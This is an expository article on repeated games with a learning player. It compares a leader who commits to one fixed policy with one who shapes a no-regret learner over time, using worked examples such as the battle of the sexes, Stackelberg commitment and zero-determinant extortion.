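# Fixed commitment and dynamic shaping: two ways to influence what a learning agent settles on

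## Repeated games with a player who learns

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times, and each player's reward in a round depends on what all of them do in that round. Classical game theory mostly assumes players who reason perfectly about the future. Newer work in economics, theoretical computer science and machine learning studies games in which one player instead learns, using an update rule that changes its behaviour with experience. The other player, called the leader here (papers also use "optimizer" and "shaper"), can influence what the learner settles on in two ways. Under fixed commitment, the leader holds one policy throughout and lets the learner adapt to it. Under dynamic shaping, the leader changes its policy over time to steer the learning, for instance by teaching the learner a habit and later exploiting it.

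### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

In the simplest setting, two players choose actions at the same time, and a table gives their payoffs. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through a standard example, the battle of the sexes, in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. The leader here is the one who prefers the opera. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

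| | Learner: Opera | Learner: Football |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Opera | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader: Football | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. If the leader goes to the opera with probability $p$, the learner's expected payoff is $p$ from Opera and $2(1-p)$ from Football. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the other player does. The learner's best response is Opera when $p$ is above 2/3 and Football when $p$ is below it, and the learner is indifferent when $p$ is exactly 2/3.

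A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Every game of this kind has at least one if players may randomise. The battle of the sexes has three. Both players can go to the opera, for payoffs of 2 and 1, or both can go to the football, for 1 and 2. In the third, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they end up at different events five times in nine and each earns 2/3 on average. The leader's payoff at equilibrium can therefore be 2, 1 or 2/3, and the definition does not determine which.

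This is common wherever players need to coordinate, and it matters even when their interests do not conflict. In the stag hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if they hunt the stag together. A hunter who goes for hare earns 3 regardless, and one who hunts the stag alone earns 1. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter will do so with probability above 2/3. Garrido-Merchán computed where two players end up if they take turns revising their choices, usually picking the better action but sometimes slipping. As slips become rare, the pair spends nearly all its time on hare, 99.995 per cent of it at the lowest noise level in the example. The players then earn 3 each instead of 4, and more practice would not help them. A leader who could convince the learner to expect stag would gain a point per round, and so would the learner.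 In the battle of the sexes, by contrast, moving play from football to opera raises the leader's payoff and lowers the learner's by the same amount.

### Three ways to learn

Suppose the leader in the battle of the sexes plays Football, Football, Opera. The learner's move in round four depends on its update rule.

Under fictitious play, the oldest of these rules, the learner counts how often the leader has taken each action, treats the frequencies as the leader's mixed strategy, and best-responds to them. The leader has chosen Opera a third of the time, below the 2/3 threshold, so the learner plays Football. Equivalently, the learner can add up what each action would have earned so far (1 for Opera, 4 for Football) and play the one with the larger total. Computer scientists call this version "follow the leader", where "the leader" is the action with the largest total, not a player.

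A serious weakness of fictitious play is that it is easy to predict. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a sequence of payoffs on which the rule earns nothing, although playing either of its two actions in every round would have earned a payoff about half the time. Any rule without randomness has the same problem, since an adversary can work out the next action and set its payoff to zero.

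Multiplicative weights softens the choice. The learner keeps a running total $U_a$ of what each action $a$ would have earned, and plays $a$ with probability

$$\frac{(1+\epsilon)^{U_a/h}}{\sum_b (1+\epsilon)^{U_b/h}},$$

where $h$ is the largest possible payoff and $\epsilon$ is a learning rate. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $h = 2$, Football's weight doubles each time the leader plays Football. The same idea turns up in boosting, optimisation and several other fields, and the survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012) treats these algorithms as instances of one method.

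A gradient learner keeps no totals. It has a current policy, here simply its probability $\beta$ of playing Opera, and after each round it shifts that policy a little in whichever direction would have raised its expected payoff. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, derived the gradient for any two-by-two game. For this table it comes to $3p - 2$, so the update is

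$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \eta\,(3p - 2),$$

with step size $\eta$, and with $\beta$ stopping at 0 or 1 when a step would carry it past. The table below follows the learner's probability of choosing Opera next, with $\eta = 0.1$.

| Update rule | At the start | After Football | After Football again | After Opera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | no data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
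| Gradient ascent | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The rules behave similarly over three rounds but differently over a longer stretch. Suppose the leader plays Football a hundred times and then switches to Opera for good. Under fictitious play, Football has accumulated 200 points, and the learner will not switch until Opera has accumulated more, which takes 201 rounds. The gradient learner reached $\beta = 0$ early on, and the other ninety-odd rounds of Football had no further effect on it, so ten rounds of Opera bring it all the way to $\beta = 1$. A leader thinking of changing course would therefore want to know which learner it faces.

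Gradient ascent extends to policies far richer than a single probability. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write the policy as a vector of parameters $\theta$, which may be the weights of a neural network, and let the learner climb its own expected return $V$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \delta\, \nabla_\theta V(\theta, \theta_{\text{leader}}),$$

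where $\delta$ is again a step size. They call this a naive learner. It improves its own payoff while treating the other agent as a fixed part of the surroundings. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), whose naive learners update between episodes (complete runs of a repeated game), the assumption is that nobody else changes from one episode to the next. That is accurate if the leader really does hold one policy, and wrong as soon as the leader moves.

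The error can lower payoffs even when nobody exploits it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. When Foerster and colleagues had two naive learners with random starting policies play it repeatedly, both learned to defect with high probability. For two-player, two-action games, Singh and colleagues proved that if both players climb their gradients in very small steps, their average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, even though their strategies may circle forever. In the battle of the sexes, this is nearly always one of the two equilibria where the players meet, and their starting strategies determine whether they meet at the opera or the football.

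### Regret

To compare learners in general, the literature measures how far each falls short of some alternative it could have followed. The usual yardstick is external regret: how much more the learner would have earned by playing its single best action throughout. Write $a_t$ for the leader's action in round $t$, $b_t$ for the learner's, and $u$ for the learner's payoff. Over $T$ rounds,

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u(a_t, b) - u(a_t, b_t)\big].$$

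If the leader again plays Football, Football, Opera and the learner answers with Opera, Opera, Football, the learner earns nothing. Playing Football in every round would have earned 4, and playing Opera in every round would have earned 1, so the external regret is 4.

Swap regret sets a harder test. The alternative may now depend on what the learner actually did: wherever it played Opera, substitute one action, and wherever it played Football, substitute another. Formally, the maximum runs over all functions $\pi$ from actions to actions,

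$$R_{\text{swap}} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u(a_t, \pi(b_t)) - u(a_t, b_t)\big].$$

For the unlucky learner, replacing every Opera with Football gains 4 in total and replacing the one Football with Opera gains 1, so the swap regret is 5. Since $\pi$ can map every action to the same substitute, swap regret is never below external regret.

With two actions, swap regret also cannot be far above external regret. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, point out that the gain from exchanging both actions is the sum of the gains from replacing each one alone, as in $4 + 1 = 5$. If external regret is small, swap regret is therefore small too. With three actions, swap regret can be large even when external regret is zero. Suppose two players play three rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and both choose rock, then both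 paper, then both scissors. Every round is a tie. If the learner had played rock throughout, it would have tied, lost and won, for a total of 0, and paper or scissors throughout would have done no better, so its external regret is zero. But if it had replaced rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock, it would have won all three rounds, so its swap regret is 3. Garrido-Merchán uses the same pattern to show that a learner who monitors only external regret can miss a steady loss.

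In an interpretation Hartline passes on, a learner who plays different actions in different rounds reveals that it had some information distinguishing those rounds. Low swap regret means that the learner has made full use of the information its choices reveal, while low external regret does not guarantee this. Ordinary software can still achieve low swap regret. *From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) gives a generic method for converting any algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. In Hartline's presentation, the learner runs one copy of the algorithm for each action and consults each copy exactly as often as it plays the corresponding action, so each copy receives only its own share of the experience.

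Three rounds are too few to evaluate a learner, so the theorems concern what happens as $T$ grows. The notation $o(T)$ stands for any quantity that, when divided by $T$, goes to zero as $T$ increases. The square root of $T$ is $o(T)$, but one hundredth of $T$ is not, because a learner with that much regret keeps losing a hundredth of a point per round. A no-regret learner is one whose expected external regret is $o(T)$ against every sequence of payoffs, so its regret per round vanishes even though its total regret may keep growing. A no-swap-regret learner meets the same condition for swap regret.

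Multiplicative weights is no-regret. Hartline shows that its expected regret per round is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$, where $k$ is the number of actions, if the learning rate suits the length of the game. In the battle of the sexes, the bound is about 0.33 points per round over a hundred rounds and 0.033 over ten thousand. Fictitious play is not no-regret because of the sequences on which it earns nothing.

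The no-regret standard also seems to describe some real behaviour. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of advertisers on the search engine Bing, most of whom bid in a way largely consistent with no-regret learning.

### Learners who go by the average

Low regret describes how well a learner does and leaves open how it gets there. For a leader who wants to predict the learner's next move, another property is more useful. Braverman and colleagues call a learner mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is clearly behind another's. Let $\sigma_{i,t}$ be what action $i$ would have earned in total through round $t$. The learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if

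$$\sigma_{i,t} < \sigma_{j,t} - \gamma T \quad \text{implies} \quad \Pr[\text{play } i \text{ in round } t] \le \gamma,$$

and it is mean-based if this holds for some $\gamma$ that shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. In the three-round example the totals are 1 for Opera and 4 for Football. With $\gamma = 0.1$ the margin $\gamma T$ is 0.3, and Opera trails by 3, so a 0.1-mean-based learner could give it a probability of at most 10 per cent in round three.

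Multiplicative weights gave Opera a probability of 20 per cent in that round, which is above the limit, but the property concerns long games. Over ten thousand rounds, with the learning rate used for the regret bound above, an action that trails by 1,000 points gets a probability below 2 per cent. Braverman and colleagues show that multiplicative weights is mean-based, and so are common variants of two other popular no-regret algorithms, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader and EXP3. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader is follow-the-leader with random noise added to the totals, and EXP3 is for learners who see only the payoff of the action they took. The gradient learner with a fixed step is not mean-based. After a hundred rounds of Football and ten of Opera, it plays Opera with certainty, even though Opera trails by 190 points.

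Mean-based learners are easy to analyse because, as Deng and colleagues observe, the running totals are essentially enough to predict the next action. Those totals are the learner's state, and every move the leader makes changes them. Only the differences between totals matter, so in a two-action game a single number describes the learner almost completely.

### Hold still or move

The leader can keep its strategy fixed or vary it over time. If the strategy is fixed, the learner faces an unchanging environment, and any no-regret rule will lead it to play the best response in all but a vanishing share of rounds, as long as that response is unique. The most the leader can earn this way is close to its Stackelberg value, the best payoff available to a player who commits to a mixed strategy and lets the other best-respond. If the leader varies its strategy, what the learner picked up early can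 still affect its later choices, even after conditions have changed. Whether this benefits the leader depends on the learner's rule. Braverman and colleagues studied a seller who faces the same buyer round after round. If the buyer's bidding rule is mean-based, a seller who varies the terms of sale over time can collect almost everything the goods are worth to the buyer. But against another no-regret rule, the seller can do no better than to post one fixed price. Since both buyers have vanishing regret, it remains to explain what separates them, and how much a leader can gain by varying its strategy when doing so helps.

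## Influence by holding one policy

To judge what a leader gains by varying its strategy, we need to know what it could earn by keeping to a single strategy. In the standard example from economics, two firms decide how much to produce. Conitzer explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016) that a firm that can fix its quantity first, and let its rival see it, may earn considerably more than if both had decided at once. Models of this kind are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, as is the most that a leader can earn by committing.

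### The Stackelberg value

Garrido-Merchán works through a small game in which commitment pays. The leader chooses the row, and its payoff again comes first.

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader: Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top earns the leader one point more than Bottom whatever the learner does. If the two players choose simultaneously and both know this, the leader plays Top, the learner responds with Left, and the leader gets 2. Top and Left is the only Nash equilibrium. If the leader could commit to Bottom, the learner's best response would be Right, and the leader would get 3.

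The leader can do better still by mixing. Suppose it plays Top with probability $p$. The learner's expected payoff is $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so the learner prefers Right when $p$ is below 1/2. While the learner plays Right, the leader's expected payoff is $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$, which increases with $p$. Above 1/2, the learner switches to Left and the leader's expected payoff falls to $1 + p$. At exactly 1/2, the learner is indifferent. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing Right, the leader earns 3.5 on average, which is the Stackelberg value of the game.

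In general, write $w(a,b)$ for the leader's payoff and, as before, $u(a,b)$ for the learner's. The leader looks for a mixed strategy, and a best response to it, that together make $w$ as large as possible. Conitzer describes how to find them by taking the learner's actions one at a time. For each action $b$, the leader asks what is the most it could earn with a strategy to which $b$ is a best response:

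$$\max_{p} \sum_a p_a\, w(a,b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a p_a\,\big[u(a,b) - u(a,b')\big] \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } b',$$

where the $p_a$ are probabilities and sum to one. The objective and the constraints are all linear in $p$, so this is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. In the example, Left is a best response when $p \ge 1/2$, and the leader's payoff of $1+p$ is then highest at $p = 1$, which gives 2. Right is a best response when $p \le 1/2$, and $3+p$ is highest at $p = 1/2$, which gives 3.5. The leader takes the larger of the two. If some action is never a best response, its program has no solution and the leader ignores it.

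Searching a grid of mixtures would be far slower than solving linear programs. A leader with ten actions who considers probabilities in steps of one per cent would have more than four trillion mixtures to try, but only one linear program to solve for each of the learner's actions. Nash equilibria are harder to compute, and nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every two-player game.

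If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the best commitment gives the leader at least as much as any Nash equilibrium. Conitzer's argument is that the leader can always commit to its own strategy from an equilibrium. Every action the follower used in that equilibrium is still a best response, so the leader can expect the one that suits it best, which is at least as good for it as the original mix. In the battle of the sexes, a leader who commits to the opera gets 2, the highest of its three equilibrium payoffs. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the best commitment gives the leader the same payoff as equilibrium. A rock-paper-scissors player loses nothing by committing to play each action a third of the time, though committing to rock would let the opponent win with paper.

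Security agencies have used these calculations in practice. An attacker may study patrols before choosing a target, so the defender looks for the random patrol schedule that works best against an attacker who has studied it. Conitzer cites several such applications, including a system for the United States Coast Guard.

### Commitment without an announcement

In the classical account, the leader cannot back out, and the other player, the follower, sees the commitment before moving. Stating a plan without being bound to it achieves nothing in a game played once. A leader who promised Bottom would still gain a point by playing Top, so the follower would expect Top and choose Left anyway. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a player is not a leader if the follower cannot observe its policy.

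When the game is repeated, the leader does not need to make a promise, because a learner responds to what the leader has done. If the leader has played Bottom in 54 per cent of the rounds so far, Right has the larger running total, and a learner that goes by totals will play Right without knowing that the leader has committed to anything. The leader may not know that it has made a commitment either. In a discussion of how to regulate pricing algorithms, Hartline remarks that nobody can distinguish a seller who strategically commits to a high price from one who posts a high price without understanding whether it is good or bad.

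The leader has to hide each move until the learner has replied. If the learner saw every draw from an even mixture in advance, it would answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right, and the leader would average 2.5. Simultaneous moves prevent this when the leader draws at random. If the leader instead alternated strictly between Top and Bottom, it would still play each half the time, but a learner that spotted the pattern could hold the leader's average to 2.5.

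The tie at $p = 1/2$ is more of a problem, because the learner has no reason to prefer Right. If it split its time evenly between the two actions, the leader would again average 2.5. Deng and colleagues get around this by proving that, against any no-regret learner and for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the leader can guarantee itself at least $(V_S - \varepsilon)T - o(T)$ over $T$ rounds, where $V_S$ is the Stackelberg value.

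The proof tilts the leader's strategy slightly. Let $\alpha$ be the optimal commitment and $b$ the response the leader wants. Deng and colleagues assume that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, which means that no mixture of its other actions does at least as well against everything the leader might play. By a standard result on linear inequalities, Farkas's lemma, there is then some leader strategy $\alpha'$ against which $b$ beats every other action by at least a fixed margin $\kappa > 0$. The leader plays the blend

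$$\alpha^* = (1-\delta)\,\alpha + \delta\,\alpha'$$

in every round. Against $\alpha$, action $b$ at least ties for best, and against $\alpha'$ it wins by $\kappa$, so against the blend it wins by at least $\delta\kappa$. Every time the learner plays something else, its expected regret for not having played $b$ throughout grows by at least $\delta\kappa$. But a no-regret learner's total regret is only $o(T)$, so the expected number of wrong replies is at most $o(T)/(\delta\kappa)$, which for a fixed tilt is still $o(T)$. In all the other rounds the leader gets the payoff it planned for, and its total is at least

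$$V_S T - \delta\,\big[V_S - w(\alpha', b)\big]\,T - o(T).$$

A small enough $\delta$ brings the middle term below $\varepsilon T$.

In the example, $\alpha'$ can be Bottom in every round, against which Right earns the learner one point more than Left. With $\delta = 0.08$, the leader plays Top 46 per cent of the time and earns 3.46 per round while the learner plays Right. Each time the learner plays Left, it loses 0.08 points in expectation and the leader loses 2. Over a million rounds, Hartline's bound limits the regret of multiplicative weights to about 1,665 points, so the learner can be expected to play Left at most about 20,800 times, and the leader averages at least 3.41. A smaller $\delta$ is not always better for the leader. With $\delta = 0.02$, the leader plays Top 49 per cent of the time and the learner loses only 0.02 points in expectation by playing Left, so the same bound allows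 about 83,000 such rounds and the leader's guaranteed average drops to 3.32.

The condition on dominated actions rules out cases in which no tilt would work. Suppose Left and Right earn the learner the same when the leader plays Bottom, and Right earns it more when the leader plays Top. A leader who wants Left can create a tie by always playing Bottom, but it cannot make Left strictly better, so the outcome depends on how the learner breaks ties.

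The leader has to know the learner's payoffs, since these determine where the tie lies. It does not have to know the learner's algorithm, and it can ignore the learner's moves. The method also works on some learners that the theorem does not cover, such as follow-the-leader. Hartline notes that this rule is optimal when the payoffs in every round are drawn independently from the same distribution, and a leader who holds one mixed strategy produces those conditions. Against some learners, no leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value, up to $o(T)$, even by changing its play.

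### Reputation with rational opponents

Thirty years earlier, economists had reached a similar conclusion about opponents who reason instead of following an update rule. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) considers one long-lived player facing a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. The opponents assign some positive probability, however small, to the long-lived player being a type that always plays the pure action the player would most like to commit to. If the long-lived player is patient enough, its payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at least close to what it would get by committing to that action. In the game above, the commitment payoff is the 3 points from Bottom, since the result concerns pure commitments.

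Manea (2016) proves in *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides, that opponents can remain sceptical for only a limited number of rounds. Suppose they initially give the committed type a probability of 1 per cent, and the leader plays Bottom in every round. An opponent plays Right if it expects Bottom with a probability above 1/2. Each time an opponent gives Bottom a probability of 1/2 or less, seeing it played at least doubles the probability that later opponents give the committed type, by Bayes' rule. Six doublings raise that probability from 1 per cent to 64 per cent, and a seventh would take it past 100, so there can be at most six rounds of doubt. In general, if the committed type starts with probability $\mu$, opponents can give its action a probability of $\pi$ or less in at most $\ln \mu / \ln \pi$ rounds.

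At worst, the leader earns 1 in each of those six rounds and 3 in every other. If each round counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before, its weighted average is lowest when all six come at the beginning, at $1 + 2 \times 0.99^6$, or about 2.88. At 90 per cent, the lowest average is about 2.06. The leader need not behave this way in equilibrium, but because it could, no equilibrium can give it a lower payoff. Manea contrasts this with the same game when everyone is certain that the long-lived player is an ordinary one, where a patient player's equilibrium payoff could lie anywhere in a wide range.

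Fudenberg and Levine add that the result needs modifying when the players do not move simultaneously, because opponents may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. For instance, a customer who never enters a shop does not find out how the shop would have treated them. It also matters that each opponent plays only once and so gains nothing by holding out for better terms. The learner in Deng and colleagues' theorem stays for the whole game and has no beliefs about types, but it does not hold out either, because its rule ignores how the leader might react.

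### Moving a learner to another equilibrium

A leader who holds one policy can also determine which of several equilibria the players reach. Suppose a fictitious-play learner in the battle of the sexes has already seen 30 rounds of Football, perhaps from an earlier partner. Its tally is 60 points for Football and none for Opera. If the leader always chooses Opera, Opera gains one point per round and overtakes Football just after their 60th round together.

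Until the learner switches, the leader sits at the opera alone and earns nothing, when it could have earned 1 point per round by joining the learner at the football. It gives up about 60 points this way. After the switch, it earns 2 points per round instead of 1, so it needs about another 60 rounds to make up the loss and breaks even around round 120. In a game of 100 rounds, it should go to the football. In a game of 1,000, it earns about 1,880 points at the opera, compared with 1,000 at the football. A leader who values later rounds less needs a discount factor of roughly 0.989 or higher for the opera to be worthwhile. The learner is worse off throughout, earning nothing for about 60 rounds and then 1 point per round, when it could have earned 2 per round with the leader at the football.

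These figures grow in proportion to the learner's history. After $n$ rounds of Football, the leader loses about $2n$ points by switching and breaks even after about $4n$ rounds. The leader gives up far fewer points to move a learner that keeps no totals. With a step size of 0.1, ten rounds at the opera are enough to move the gradient learner from football to opera. The leader collects an expected 9 points over those rounds, compared with 10 if it had gone along with football, and catches up by the eleventh round.

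The same tactic can benefit both players. In the stag hunt, after 30 rounds of hare, the learner's tally for stag is 60 points below its tally for hare, and each round in which the leader hunts stag closes the gap by one point. The leader therefore earns 1 point per round instead of 3 for about 60 rounds, losing 120 points. Once the learner switches to stag, the leader earns one point more per round than it did from hare, so it breaks even about 180 rounds after it starts hunting stag. The learner earns 3 points per round from hare until it switches, and 4 afterwards.

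A leader who holds one policy may have no influence when there are many learners. Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, studied one rational player among people who learn, and when short-sighted play is justified. Suppose twenty learners with a history of Football are randomly re-paired each round with twenty partners, one of whom is the leader. If the leader always chooses the opera and the other nineteen partners keep choosing football, a learner meets someone who chose the opera about once in twenty rounds, far short of the two-thirds that would change its mind. The leader gives up a point per round without changing anyone's behaviour, so it would do better to make the short-sighted choice and go to the football. Fudenberg and Levine's opponents also met the leader only once each, but they could all consult its record, whereas these learners know only what has happened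 to them.

### Fixed policies with memory

In all these examples the leader ignores what the learner does. A fixed policy can also respond to recent moves, as long as the rule for responding stays the same. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much difference this makes. In the usual version, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. A leader who commits to a mixture of cooperating and defecting, regardless of past moves, can earn at most 1 per round, because the learner's best response is always to defect.

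Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that a leader who remembers just one round can demand a fixed and unequal share of the gains from cooperation. Game theorists already knew that long repeated games have equilibria in which one player earns more than the other. According to *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, the new discovery was a class of strategies that ensure their user never earns less than the opponent and may earn more.

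Press and Dyson work with matrices and arrange for a determinant to vanish, which is why they call these "zero-determinant" strategies. There is also a shorter derivation. The leader's policy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, $p_1$ to $p_4$, which apply after the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the leader's move first and C for cooperate. Let $v_{CC}$, $v_{CD}$, $v_{DC}$ and $v_{DD}$ be the shares of rounds that end in each outcome over a very long game. The leader cooperates in a share $v_{CC} + v_{CD}$ of the rounds. Its policy, applied to the preceding rounds, must produce the same share, so

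$$v_{CC} + v_{CD} = p_1 v_{CC} + p_2 v_{CD} + p_3 v_{DC} + p_4 v_{DD},$$

which rearranges to

$$(p_1 - 1)\,v_{CC} + (p_2 - 1)\,v_{CD} + p_3\, v_{DC} + p_4\, v_{DD} = 0.$$

This holds however the learner plays, and the leader chooses the coefficients. Let it set each of them to $\phi$ times the leader's surplus in that outcome minus $\chi$ times the learner's, where a player's surplus is its payoff minus the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. The left-hand side is then $\phi\,[(s_L - 1) - \chi(s_N - 1)]$, with $s_L$ and $s_N$ the average scores of the leader and the learner. Since it equals zero,

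$$s_L - 1 = \chi\,(s_N - 1).$$

The leader's surplus is always $\chi$ times the learner's. Press and Dyson call $\chi$ the extortion factor. The scale $\phi$ must be small enough that all four probabilities lie between 0 and 1. For $\chi = 3$, $\phi$ can be at most 1/13, and Press and Dyson use half of that, 1/26.

| Last round (leader, learner) | Leader's surplus | Learner's surplus | Leader's minus 3 × learner's | Leader cooperates next with probability |
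|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against a learner who always defects, the leader soon stops cooperating permanently, and both average 1 point. If the learner cooperates at random half the time, the leader cooperates in 7 rounds out of 24 and averages 2.56, while the learner averages 1.52. If the learner always cooperates, the leader cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and the scores are 3.73 and 1.91. The leader then earns more than the 3 points each would get from mutual cooperation. The learner earns much less than 3, but nearly twice what it gets by always defecting.

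A learner that tries to improve its own score ends up cooperating because the equation ties the two scores together. The learner can raise its own score only by raising the leader's three times as much, and both scores are highest when it cooperates fully. Press and Dyson calculated that, with these numbers, if a learner starts out always defecting, a small increase in its probability of cooperating after mutual defection raises its score by 15/13 of that increase. They did not prove that every sequence of score-improving steps leads to full cooperation, but it did in their simulations. With an extortion factor of 5 and ten different ways of weighting the learner's steps, the leader reached its maximum score of 3.94 every time, while the learner scored 1.59.

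The argument applies to a learner that judges whole strategies by their long-run score. In any single round, defecting still scores higher whatever the leader does. Learners that use multiplicative weights or fictitious play keep a running total of what each action would have scored against the leader's actual moves. Defect is ahead after every round, so they settle on it. Their totals don't account for how the leader would have moved if the learner had cooperated. A fixed policy with memory can therefore score well above the one-round Stackelberg value, but only against a learner that can detect how its own actions affect the leader's. Press and Dyson derived their policies algebraically, while the Good Shepherd, a trained agent, searches for good fixed policies through experience with learners.

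As the extortion factor rises, the leader's best score approaches 13/3, but the learner's approaches 1, and its incentive to cooperate disappears. The slope at full defection also depends on the payoffs, and would turn negative if mutual defection paid more than 2.5 instead of 1. When two extortioners meet, each tries to enforce a surplus that is a multiple of the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, found that this makes extortion unstable in large populations, where strategies spread according to their average payoff. Extortion helps such populations escape mutual defection, but is then replaced by generous strategies, whose users never earn more than the other player.

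A learner that understands its situation can also refuse the leader's demand. It defects, which holds both players to a payoff of 1, in the hope that the leader will settle for a smaller factor. Press and Dyson point out that this can work only if the leader is paying attention. If the leader has set its strategy and stopped watching, the learner gives up its own gains for nothing. A leader that lowers its demand when the learner resists has started to change its policy in response to what the learner is learning.

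## Influence by changing policy over time

A leader that shapes a learner can change its policy on a schedule or in response to what the learner does. For example, an extortioner might lower its demand after 500 rounds regardless of what has happened, or lower it when the learner stops cooperating. If the learner's rule is deterministic and the leader knows the rule, a schedule works just as well, because the leader can work out every reply in advance. Responding to the learner helps when the leader is unsure of the rule or cannot predict what the learner will experience.

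To measure what shaping can earn, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, let the leader choose a whole sequence of mixed strategies, one per round, and score the sequence by the replies it draws from a given learner. Write $p_t$ for the leader's mixed strategy in round $t$ and $q_t$ for the learner's, which depends on $p_1, \dots, p_{t-1}$. The trajectory value is the best average payoff over all such sequences:

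$$V_{\text{traj}} = \sup_{p_1, \dots, p_T} \ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} w(p_t, q_t).$$

The available sequences include playing the same strategy in every round and any play that a fixed policy with memory produces. The trajectory value is therefore at least what the best fixed policy earns against the same learner. It can be below the Stackelberg value, which is defined for a follower who best-responds. In the game where committing to an even mix of Top and Bottom was worth 3.5, no leader could earn more than 2 against a learner who always played Left.

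### Top, then Bottom

Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which the trajectory value is well above the Stackelberg value. The learner has three actions, and the leader's payoff again comes first.

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Mid | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the leader commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the leader loses 2 points per round. If it commits to Bottom at most half the time, it earns 0 when the learner plays Left and at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0, which the leader can get by committing to Bottom exactly half the time, provided the learner breaks the tie between Mid and Right by playing Right.

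Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the leader plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. As an idealisation, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest running total. The table shows the three totals, ignoring the first round, when they are all zero and the learner could play any action.

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next action | Leader's total |
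|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left or Right | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Mid or Right | 900 |

While the leader plays Top, Left builds up a small lead and Mid falls far behind. When the leader switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds and Right takes the lead. Mid gains a point per round but needs all 500 rounds to recover. The leader collects 2 points in each of the last 450 rounds, for a total of about 900. The learner finishes with zero points and no external regret.

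Over the whole game, the leader has played Top and Bottom equally often, as it would under the committed even mix. Only the order is different, but it greatly affects the leader's payoff. If the leader played Bottom for 500 rounds and then Top for 500, Mid would be ahead throughout and the leader would lose 2,000 points.

In the last 450 rounds, the learner is not best-responding to the leader's current play. It plays Right, which earns nothing, although Mid would earn it a point per round. It avoids Mid because Mid would have lost it 500 points in earlier rounds. In the battle of the sexes, the leader moved a learner from one equilibrium, football, to another, opera. Here, no equilibrium of the one-round game includes Right, so shaping can also keep a learner away from equilibrium for a long time.

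This can't go on indefinitely. If the leader kept playing Bottom, Mid would overtake Right in round 1,001 and the leader would start losing 2 points per round. To put Left back in front, the leader would have to play Top for 4,500 rounds while the learner played Right, losing 9,000 points. The plan works because the leader knows when the game will end.

The idealisation also overstates the leader's payoff in a game this short. With the learning rate used for Hartline's regret bound, a learner using multiplicative weights would play Left only about 69 per cent of the time after 500 rounds of Top, and the leader loses 2 points whenever it plays Top and the learner plays either of its other actions. The leader would average about 0.26 per round instead of 0.9, or about 0.80 over 100,000 rounds with the learning rate adjusted to match. In Deng and colleagues' theorem, the learner's payoff of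 0.1 also shrinks as the game gets longer, which brings the leader's average up to 1.

### The learner's totals as a position

Deng and colleagues turn the search for a good schedule into a control problem. The learner's totals for its $N$ actions are the coordinates of a point in $N$-dimensional space. Each action has a region of this space where its total is the highest. The leader's play moves the point, and the region containing the point determines the learner's reply.

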